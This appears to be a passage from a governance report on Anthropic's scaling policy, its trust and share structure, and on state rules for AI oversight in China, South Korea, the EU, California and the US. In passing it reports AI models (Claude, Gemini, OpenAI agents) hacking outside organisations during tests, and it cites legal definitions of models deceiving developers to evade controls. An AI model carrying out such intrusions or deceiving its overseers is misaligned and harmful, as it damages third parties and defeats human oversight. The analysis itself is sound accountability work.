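| Change to the policy or its thresholds | chief executive and RSO | board of directors | gives advice |
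| Choice of outside reviewers | Anthropic, in consultation with the directors | trust | can refuse |

Anthropic's directors make the final decision on capability thresholds. Three of the company's four updates between April and July 2026 changed a threshold. Anthropic published its reasons each time, and some of the old wording was unclear, but a reviewer can't hold the company to a limit for long if the limit changes every couple of months.

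The policy also sets no maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August gives likelihoods in words in its headings. It calls unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment (a model having harmful goals that nobody has detected) "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Two readers could agree with both phrases and have very different numbers in mind. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude is an odd choice of reviewer because the assessment concerns whether Claude itself is dangerous.

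The Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves decisions under it and receives reports of violations. In October 2024 the post passed from Sam McCandlish to Jared Kaplan, both co-founders of Anthropic. A co-founder understands the models and has the standing to stop a project, but also has a lot of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 242 million shares for Kaplan, worth roughly $26 billion at the closing price on 30 November 2026.

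### Reporting a breach

Staff can report possible noncompliance anonymously or under their own names. They can choose from at least two recipients, including the RSO and an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. For reports about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board of directors.

Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly, protect the people who make them, and document its findings. The directors get a quarterly update on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, Anthropic must tell the directors promptly and "may" tell the public. OpenAI's framework has no comparable rule for passing serious reports to its safety committee.

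The procedure has no separate route for a report about the chief executive, although he makes the main decisions jointly with the RSO. An employee would have to report to one of the usual recipients, who probably answer to him. The policy doesn't list the trustees as recipients, although they would be well placed to receive such a report because they have no job or shares at the company to lose.

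In February 2026 Anthropic expanded its reporting channels and added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. This could bring problems to light earlier, since an employee who is unsure about a rule may not want to accuse a colleague of breaking it. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI's exit agreements included such terms until 2024.

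Employees can only report what they can see, and most now see slightly less of Anthropic's Risk Reports. Before July 2026, the company was to share the unredacted reports with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it must share them with at least 200 people, while the others get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of its stock-market filing, so 200 is less than 4% of staff. Anthropic says some information is too sensitive to share widely in a fast-growing company.

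About once a year, an outside firm must also check whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but it doesn't judge whether the resulting decisions were good.

### How the trust works

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. Like OpenAI's commercial arm, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that this legal status wasn't enough, because the law allows directors to consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. The trust is meant to provide that accountability.

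The trust holds a single share, called Class T, which has no economic value but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. It gained its seats in stages, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to persuade its directors to do so, or replace them with others who would.

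Anthropic chose the first trustees, and serving trustees choose later ones. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) compares this to how a hospital's directors appoint their successors. The trustees consult Anthropic first, which gives the company some influence but no formal veto. Paul Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's safety committee, was one of the original trustees.

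The trust is designed to have five members. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, joined in 2025, and in January Anthropic (2026) announced that it had appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California. None of the three is a technical AI researcher. Zvi calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Their expertise may be enough for choosing directors, but the trust may also have to decide whether a Risk Report's argument about competitors is sound, which would require outside experts.

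Early in 2026, Anthropic's board of directors consisted of Amodei; his sister Daniela, the company's president; the investor Yasmin Razavi; Jay Kreps; Reed Hastings of Netflix; and the newly appointed Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust then added a seventh director, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, according to the notice *Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan to Board of Directors*.

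Narasimhan and Liddell also make up a new safety and risk committee of the board. Narasimhan knows how a heavily regulated industry tests dangerous products. But OpenAI's equivalent committee includes two AI researchers and has explicit power to halt releases. Anthropic's RSP doesn't mention the new committee.

### What the share sale changed

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Buyers got Class A shares, which together carry 49.9% of the votes on general matters. The seven co-founders hold the other 50.1% through one Class F share, and that percentage stays the same however many new shares the company issues. The trust still elects a majority of the board, and the founders now have the most votes in elections for the remaining directors.

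The trust's power over the board was intended to make directors more independent, but it also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the stock exchange's rules, so Anthropic doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on its nominating committee.

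When most of the founders have left, the Class F share will disappear and the trust will hold the most power in the company. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

### Whether anyone can override the trust

A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the original trust, or take away its powers, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defended this in 2023 by saying that the trust was an experiment and that the company needed a way to correct a bad design. The required majorities would rise as the trust gained power.

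Critics thought the provision might leave the trust with little power. In a forum discussion called *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, one participant concluded that the trust "won't provide a meaningful check on Anthropic in practice". The same person thought the law was less of an obstacle than Anthropic's general counsel seemed to believe. Directors of a public benefit corporation could dismiss a chief executive at great cost to shareholders and still win in court if they had used a reasonable process to weigh the shareholders' interests.

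After the share sale, the danger to the trust comes from the founders, who according to Zvi can overrule it if the employees join them. Employees vote through a separate class of shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely according to how many shares they have pledged to charity. New investors alone cannot remove the trust to get higher profits, which addresses the threat critics worried about most. But the trust is also supposed to check the founders. If it tried to remove Amodei, the people who could overrule it would be Amodei, his six co-founders and staff who may well side with him. At OpenAI in 2023, more than 90% of employees sided with the chief executive against the directors.

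Anthropic's justification for giving the founders this power, as far as it has offered one, is the statement in its filing that they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company declined to comment to Reuters, whose report The Standard carried.

### The lapses of October 2024

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP and disclosed four breaches:

- It finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline.
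- It replaced the placeholder tasks in a test of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- It ran some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- In one domain, it hadn't designed its tests to show that the model was a safe distance below the threshold. The policy called for a sixfold margin in scale.

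Anthropic judged that all four breaches posed minimal risk. This is plausible for the three-day delay, but the last two matter more, because a test that underestimates a model's capabilities can make it look safe when it isn't. Anthropic began tracking the missing techniques systematically, but it mostly dealt with the breaches by loosening the rules. It extended the test interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin, which it said current science could not support.

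Few companies have published a list of their own breaches like this one, and a company that gets only criticism for it may not publish another. Still, Anthropic itself found the breaches, judged their severity and chose the remedy, and its account doesn't mention any consequence for a person or a model.

### The safeguards of May 2025

The policy did affect the release of Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic had not established that the model could significantly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it released the model with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards as a precaution. Each level is a set of security and deployment measures, and those for ASL-3 included classifiers that block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

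These measures use computing power and sometimes refuse legitimate users. Anthropic had committed to them in writing before it knew which model would need them, and had spent months building them. It has since called the pressure created by such commitments a success of the RSP, and even Zvi, who criticises the policy's later versions, gives the company credit for it.

But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, so Anthropic no longer had to protect the weights against a skilled employee who wanted to steal them.

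Anthropic argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and that a trick for bypassing the safeguards would give them this access more easily than a theft would. Only a few employees could have carried out a theft anyway. This is reasonable up to a point, but one employee who stole the weights and put them online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model. The timing looks worse than the argument, because Anthropic made the change, which it called "minor", just before it had to meet the standard, when it had the strongest reason to want an easier one.

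### How version 3.0 dropped the pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". The commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, the 2025 version let Anthropic reduce the risk by other means in the meantime.

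Version 3.0, which Anthropic announced on 24 February 2026, ended this. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to carry out the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet happened.

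Anthropic still promises to pause, but in fewer cases. It will delay development if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if all the competitors at that level have strong safeguards and its own are worse. In every other case, it would "strongly consider" a pause.

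In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi argues that Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on and made future agreements between companies and governments harder. He thanks the company for admitting it in advance. In a second post, he calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it whenever it likes. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change from inside the company, maintains that the specific commitments were a mistake in the first place.

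Karnofsky has a point, since by 2026 some of the old thresholds were hard to apply. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming difficult and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. Still, a vague threshold is a reason to write a clearer one. The argument about competitors is what justifies dropping the pledge, and it would have been just as true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge with rivals already ahead of it.

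If Anthropic followed its usual rule for policy changes, the directors approved version 3.0 after consulting the trust. It isn't known what the trustees advised. The trust could not have blocked the change under that rule, though in theory it could have replaced directors who voted for it. Two months later Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews and to approve the choice of reviewers, so the trustees gained somewhat more say over individual reports.

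### The intrusions disclosed in July

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations during tests. Staff found this by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic published the finding on its own website, whereas Google confirmed similar incidents of its own only after a newspaper asked about them.

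Anthropic then halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it announced on 31 August. The RSP probably didn't require either step, since it has no cyber threshold and no rule for accidents in testing. The company may have wanted to prevent another intrusion, or to look more responsible than OpenAI, which had attacked Hugging Face that month. Management chose to take these steps, and different managers could have decided otherwise without breaking the policy.

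### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's highest threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. The company treats it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. To meet the second condition, progress must be twice the fastest rate Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research, and twice the rate it would otherwise expect. Automation must also be a plausible and substantial cause. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective scale (more computing power combined with better algorithms), doubling the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

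The evaluation group METR studied whether this was happening. It worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and had access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it was very unsure.

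An estimate of 1.9 is very close to the threshold, and the interval includes values on both sides. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the baseline years might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. The conclusion therefore depended largely on who interpreted the figures. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought the threshold seemed to have been crossed.

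Anthropic seems to have agreed within days. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that by 10 November, the wording in the company's filing had changed from "may imminently meet" the threshold to "has met" it. The article is AI-written and takes this from another organisation, so it is weak evidence for the exact wording. It also relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP on the eve of the share sale.

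Investors may have welcomed the admission, since Zvi reads the filing as presenting AI that improves itself as the core of the business plan. The admission also had milder consequences than it might have had a year earlier. In the 2025 version of the policy, dramatic acceleration of AI research was a threshold with its own required safeguards. Under the current version, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical development work, pursue ambitious security research, assess its models' alignment systematically and test its safeguards harder. It doesn't have to stop while it does this, unless one of the conditions about competitors applies.

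### The delay of November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and that no specific incident had caused the delay. He would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, and was moving technical staff to safety work and building more secure computing systems.

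Amodei called the six-week delay substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, Anthropic could hardly have had the clear lead that would oblige it to delay, so it probably did more than its policy required. The delay did not obviously reduce investors' support. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, to $106.45, though possibly for other reasons.

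The announcement also included a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained model to research future ones, which may matter more than the delay. The RSP allows up to 30 days to publish an analysis after the company determines that an internal model is significantly riskier, and Anthropic can use the model in the meantime. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October, so the company now makes such decisions about once a month. Two weeks would give reviewers time to object before Anthropic uses a model to help build its successor.

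Amodei explained all of this in an essay of more than 4,000 words. The press reports on it do not mention a decision by the RSO, the directors or the trust.

### Outside review of Risk Reports

Anthropic must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and is also "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the RSO, the chief executive, the directors or the trust judge that outsiders could not meaningfully assess its conclusions from the public version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* called the capability threshold "a very high bar". Nine months later Anthropic had apparently reached it, so the requirement should apply to its next significantly redacted report. At the policy's normal pace, that report is due by February 2027.

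Under the policy, neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not be related to its staff or live with them. Together, the reviewers must see every section of the report, and Anthropic may remove material only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic asks them to respond publicly within 30 days. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them, and must comment on whether the redactions were justified.

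The outside reviewers cannot block a decision, however. They receive the report within a week of when the directors and the trust do, which is normally after the executives have approved it. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the review finished before the directors and trustees consider the report, which would make the review much more useful to them.

METR's study of AI research was not a review of a Risk Report, so it had different terms, and Anthropic had the right to censor any non-public information. METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish acknowledged that "we redacted a lot". He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show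 other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He also said that METR had been completely free to reach its own conclusions, and its unflattering findings support that claim.

McCandlish's defence of the redactions is hard to dismiss, but it would justify hiding almost anything about why progress is accelerating. One solution is to show the full evidence to people who can act on it without publishing it. The trustees could request this through a private review, which the policy allows.

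### The embedded evaluators

In his essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would let third-party evaluators work inside the company. It was the only one of his proposals for slowing AI development that Anthropic promised to carry out alone. OpenAI matched the pledge and signed agreements with four organisations in November.

Anthropic's progress is less clear. McCandlish stressed that METR's study began well before the pledge and was separate from it. Scripps News says Anthropic was already working with third-party evaluators by 30 November, but doesn't name them or give their terms. As of early December, it is therefore uncertain which systems and messages they may see, whether they can talk to staff freely, and what they may publish without permission. In his November essay, Amodei called for a law requiring evaluators with "employee-like access", and he presumably wants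 it to apply to Anthropic at least as strictly as to its competitors.

The terms should also cover urgent findings. An evaluator who can only write a report will be too slow if a model is about to start training its successor, and one who can only tell management depends on the people who approved the model. The RSP's reporting channels are for Anthropic staff. An evaluator with employee-like access would need to be able to use them too, and to go straight to the trustees with complaints about Amodei or the RSO.

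## Boards and reporting duties set by governments

The ethics boards described so far exist because a company chose to create them, and in most cases the company can change or abolish them. Some governments now require such bodies, or require companies to assign responsibility for safety and report accidents. This was the position in December 2026:

| | Who decides how much risk is acceptable | Who must hear about a problem | If the company does nothing |
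|---|---|---|---|
| China, ethics review measures | the company's committee, under criteria set by the state | the committee, when a project's risks change | authorities can punish the company and committee members under other laws |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | mainly the company | the science ministry, for the largest models | the ministry can order a correction; fines are small and at first suspended |
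| EU, code of practice | the company, which must justify its limits to the regulator | the EU's AI Office, within 2 to 15 days of a serious incident | the European Commission can restrict the model or fine the company |
| California, SB 53 | the company | the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days of a critical incident | the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| White House Accord | the company | nobody, as a legal duty | no legal penalty |

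### China's committees

In 2023, ten Chinese state bodies, led by the science ministry, issued trial measures on ethics review. The measures took effect on 1 December and cover all of science, from animal experiments to AI. According to CSET's translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025), companies, universities, research institutes and hospitals must set up a review committee if they work in a field such as AI or medicine and their research involves "sensitive" areas of ethics. Other organisations may set one up if they need it. The measures don't define "sensitive", so a company has some room to conclude that it needs no committee.

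A committee must have at least seven members, including experts in the relevant technology, people with a background in ethics or law, people from outside the organisation, and both men and women. Members serve for up to five years and can be reappointed. The company must provide staff, an office and money, and ensure that the committee can work independently. But the measures don't specify who appoints or can dismiss the members, so presumably management does both.

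At least five members must attend a meeting, and a decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present, which means four votes if five attend. Work can't start without approval, so two sceptics at a five-member meeting can hold up a project, but rejecting it also takes four votes.

A project's leader applies to the committee with a project plan, a list of ethical risks and an emergency plan. The committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, ask for changes or refuse. Applicants can appeal, but only to the same committee. The committee checks approved projects at least once a year and can suspend or end them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, by comparison, can only recommend that leadership stop a release.

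The committee has to judge whether the risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits. The measures set no maximum probability of harm. They define "minimal" risk as the kind people meet in daily life or at a health check-up, but this definition only determines whether two members can review a project under a simplified procedure.

### The second review

Some projects also need a review by outside experts. The 2023 list has seven types of research, three of which concern AI:

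- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems used where safety or health is at stake.

The company's own committee reviews such a project first. If it approves, the company applies to the provincial authority or the responsible ministry, which appoints a panel of at least five experts, none of whom may be from the company's committee. The panel checks whether the committee's opinion was lawful and reasonable, and two-thirds of all panel members must agree on a verdict. The authority usually replies within 30 days. The committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion, and afterwards checks the project at least every six months.

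This is a stronger outside check than most companies have accepted voluntarily, because the state picks the panel and the review comes before the work. Its weakness is that the company's own committee decides whether a project belongs on the list, much as Microsoft and OpenAI decided what their joint board saw. A Chinese company that leaves out a project that belongs on the list would at least be breaking a rule, but the rule can be enforced only if someone notices the omission.

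The list also reflects different priorities from those of Western companies' safety policies. It clearly covers a chatbot that can influence public opinion, but it is much less clear whether it covers a model that could help somebody break into a power grid or make a biological weapon, the kinds of risk most capability thresholds address.

### Penalties and complaints

The 2023 measures prohibit starting a project without the required approval, going beyond what the committee approved, forging review documents and interfering with a review. Committee members can also be liable, for example for neglecting their duties or doing favours for an applicant. Personal liability gives members a reason to resist pressure from management, although it might also discourage qualified people from joining.

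The measures set no fines of their own and leave penalties to other laws and to whichever agency has jurisdiction. The penalty for a breach therefore depends on what else the company did. A company that skipped a review but handled all its data properly may face little penalty.

Anyone may report a breach to the organisation or to the authorities. The organisation is supposed to investigate first. If the organisation or the person in charge of it is under suspicion, a higher authority takes over, or the province's science department if there is none. Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal procedures have no comparable route for complaints about the chief executive.

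### The AI measures of 2026

China published a draft of separate rules for AI in August 2025. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* describes the aim as confirming that a technology doesn't endanger human lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". China adopted the final version, also a trial, on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2026), and announced it on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The rules took effect as soon as they were issued.

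Under the new measures, a committee must consider six subjects: human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, accountability and privacy. Controllability comes closest to the concerns of Western safety policies. The committee asks whether the system copes with extreme situations and interference, whether users can intervene in its operation, and whether the developer has plans for monitoring and emergencies. The measures don't specify what counts as an adequate answer to these questions.

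An organisation without a suitable committee can send its projects to a "service center", a specialised body that local or national authorities may set up. The authorities can also ask these centres to run the second review. The same centre cannot conduct both reviews of a project, so it never checks its own work. It could still have a commercial reason to be lenient if companies can choose among several centres and pay for the service.

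An explainer in the trade newspaper 中国电子报 (China Electronics News) describes support for smaller firms as a way to lower compliance costs. It confirms that the new list for expert review consists of the three AI categories from 2023.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) says that all companies developing AI must have a committee. The requirement in its unofficial translation of the rules is narrower, because it refers back to the 2023 rule about sensitive research. The commentary also says that companies must submit proof of ethics review when they register their algorithms with the state, but none of the rules' 37 articles contains this requirement.

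One article may exempt many well-known products from the second review. Expert review may be unnecessary if a generative AI service already needs registration or approval under other rules that include ethical requirements. This avoids duplication, but the officials who register a chatbot may then be the only outsiders who examine its ethics, and they may lack the independence or expertise of a review panel.

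The penalties again come from other laws, including those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Companies and authorities must provide channels for reporting violations. The measures set no deadline for reporting an accident, but a project's leader must promptly tell the committee or service centre if the ethical risks change.

### What is known about compliance

The industry ministry piloted the system from 1 June to 30 November 2026. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) lists tasks such as guiding the creation of committees, exploring service centres and improving the reporting of reviews. These tasks suggest that many of the institutions in the April measures did not yet exist. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) describes the pilot as requiring companies and research institutions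 to carry out reviews.

Participating provinces would each nominate one or two cities, according to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026). Provincial authorities would conduct at least three expert reviews during the six-month pilot. Three is a low target for regions chosen because they host national AI pilot zones, although a small number makes sense for testing a procedure. The ministry planned to monitor progress monthly and reward the best regions with publicity and funding. These rewards give cities more reason to hold many reviews than to report that they went badly.

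In late August the ministry said that several cities were carrying out reviews (姜, 2026, *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查*). No results seem to have been published by early December, days after the pilot ended, so it is unknown how many projects the committees rejected or changed, or whether anyone has been punished for skipping a review.

The other evidence is limited. *创新主体科技伦理治理能力建设* (夏, 王 and 葛, 2026) reports a survey of 313 Chinese organisations that do research and development. The survey found some progress, but also incomplete rules, ineffective reviews and poor monitoring of risks. The need to improve was most urgent at companies. The paper covers science and technology in general and appeared in January 2026, before the AI measures, so it mainly shows how the 2023 system was working. By then the duty to have a committee had been in force for about two years.

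Some companies have since set up committees. Soul App, a social network that uses AI to detect emotions, announced one in June 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). Soul App's products include AI companionship, which raises obvious questions for such a committee, but the announcement is weak evidence that the committee will refuse anything.

China has other tools for the risks that the ethics measures treat only briefly. Rules from May 2026 require developers of AI agents to improve how they detect and block improper behaviour. The rules also identify "operational loss of control" as a security risk. China has started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that the country relies on developers' duties, state-backed standards and outside testing, and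 has not proposed placing independent monitors inside companies. For a frontier model, these tests and standards may matter more than the ethics committee.

### South Korea's optional committees

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It allows, but does not require, companies, universities and research institutes to create "private autonomous" ethics committees. These committees are meant to check that their organization's work follows the country's AI ethics principles, study risks to safety and human rights, and train staff.

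A company that creates a committee can largely decide how it works, but the committee must include both men and women, people who can judge social and ethical questions, and someone from outside the organisation. The government can offer guidelines. The Act doesn't make the committee's conclusions binding or require the company to report when it ignores them.

The legal duties fall on the company itself. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce risks, have a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The government sets the computing threshold for these duties, which determines which companies must manage risk but not how much risk they may accept.

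If the ministry suspects a violation, it can investigate and order the company to stop or correct it. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a trivial amount for a large AI company. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. During that period, a company that neither creates a committee nor manages its risks properly faces mainly official pressure and bad publicity.

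### The EU's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require an ethics board either. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, and to report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements and show how it does so.

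The safety chapter divides responsibility among people with different incentives. A committee of the board, or of a similar supervisory body, oversees the risks. Executives such as the head of research must manage the risks their own work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors their risk management and is not allowed to run the business activities that produce the risk. Someone such as the head of internal audit assures the supervisory body that the whole process is working.

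This would fill a gap in most of the company policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, which gave internal audit no role. It would also make it harder for executives to be the only judges of their own plans. But unlike the attorneys general's conditions on OpenAI, the code doesn't give the oversight committee an explicit power to stop a release, and it doesn't require the committee to approve each one.

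Companies also set their own risk thresholds under the code. They must define measurable levels of risk (usually by what a model can do), explain why a given level is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. They may proceed only if the model meets these criteria. Each company must send its framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, so a company with a very lenient threshold at least has to defend it to a regulator.

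The deadlines for reporting a serious incident depend on the harm. A company has 2 days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It reports to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities, and sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident.

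These rules would probably cover an attack like the one OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, if the duties apply to the model involved. The public would not necessarily learn about the attack from the reports, which go to authorities.

Under the code, companies should also remind staff each year of the whistleblower policy, allow them to challenge decisions about risk, and not retaliate against anyone who takes information to the authorities.

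If a company does nothing, the Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, require safeguards, or restrict the model's sale in the EU. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, enough to affect a decision about a release. The Commission gained these powers only in August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will use them.

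### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they set capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and what "internal governance practices" ensure that they follow their own procedures.

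California's law lets the company decide the content of these practices. A developer could comply by having an independent committee approve every release or by making one executive responsible. A developer that significantly changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can therefore enforce the limits a company sets but cannot choose them, and the company can relax a limit if it explains why.

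The rules on internal reports are much more specific. Large developers must have an anonymous channel through which employees who work on critical safety risks can report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to the public. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation. It must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that officer or director.

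Directors receive the quarterly update without having to ask for it, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't guarantee. But a concern raised just after one update might not reach them for three months, and a release could easily happen before then. The law also doesn't require directors to do anything after reading the update.

Companies may not retaliate against covered employees who take such concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue. If they show that the report contributed to their treatment, the company needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. The protection covers only people whose job involves critical safety risks, so an engineer in another team who notices a problem may have to rely on more general laws. It also doesn't mention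 reports to private evaluators or journalists. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October probably did work that qualified, but the dispute partly concerned contacts with outside organisations, which SB 53 doesn't clearly protect.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of a critical incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The intrusions by Gemini and Claude during testing are not known to have hurt anyone, so their developers could argue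 that this law did not require them to report the intrusions.

A company has no general duty to tell the state when it breaches its own framework. If a team skipped a required test, the attorney general might never find out unless the company misled the public about it, an incident followed, or an employee reported it. Only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties. The state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how often anyone has used these channels.

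### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. An audit could find a skipped test even if there is no accident or whistleblower, which would help with the biggest weakness in California's approach.

How much the audit duty achieves will depend on what auditors compare the company with. If they check only whether a developer followed its own framework, the company still sets the threshold. Auditors also need to report breaches to someone who can act on them, and a report that goes only to management would add less than one that also reaches the directors or the state. As of December 2026, the duty doesn't yet require anyone to report a breach, and no company can violate it.

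### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, a board committee and an outside auditor, a structure similar to the EU code's division of responsibility. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police".

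The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Companies can still set their own thresholds. If a committee or an auditor finds a breach, no one is legally required to tell the government, and the government can't fine the company for ignoring the finding. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", which may take on this role.

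The committee changes little for OpenAI and Anthropic, since both already had one that deals with safety. The accord could matter more for a signatory whose board had no such committee, or for any company that had never let an outsider check its controls. A company that falsely claimed to follow the accord might face a lawsuit for misleading the public or its investors. But a company that openly withdrew would have made no false claim, so it would lose only whatever goodwill it had gained by signing.

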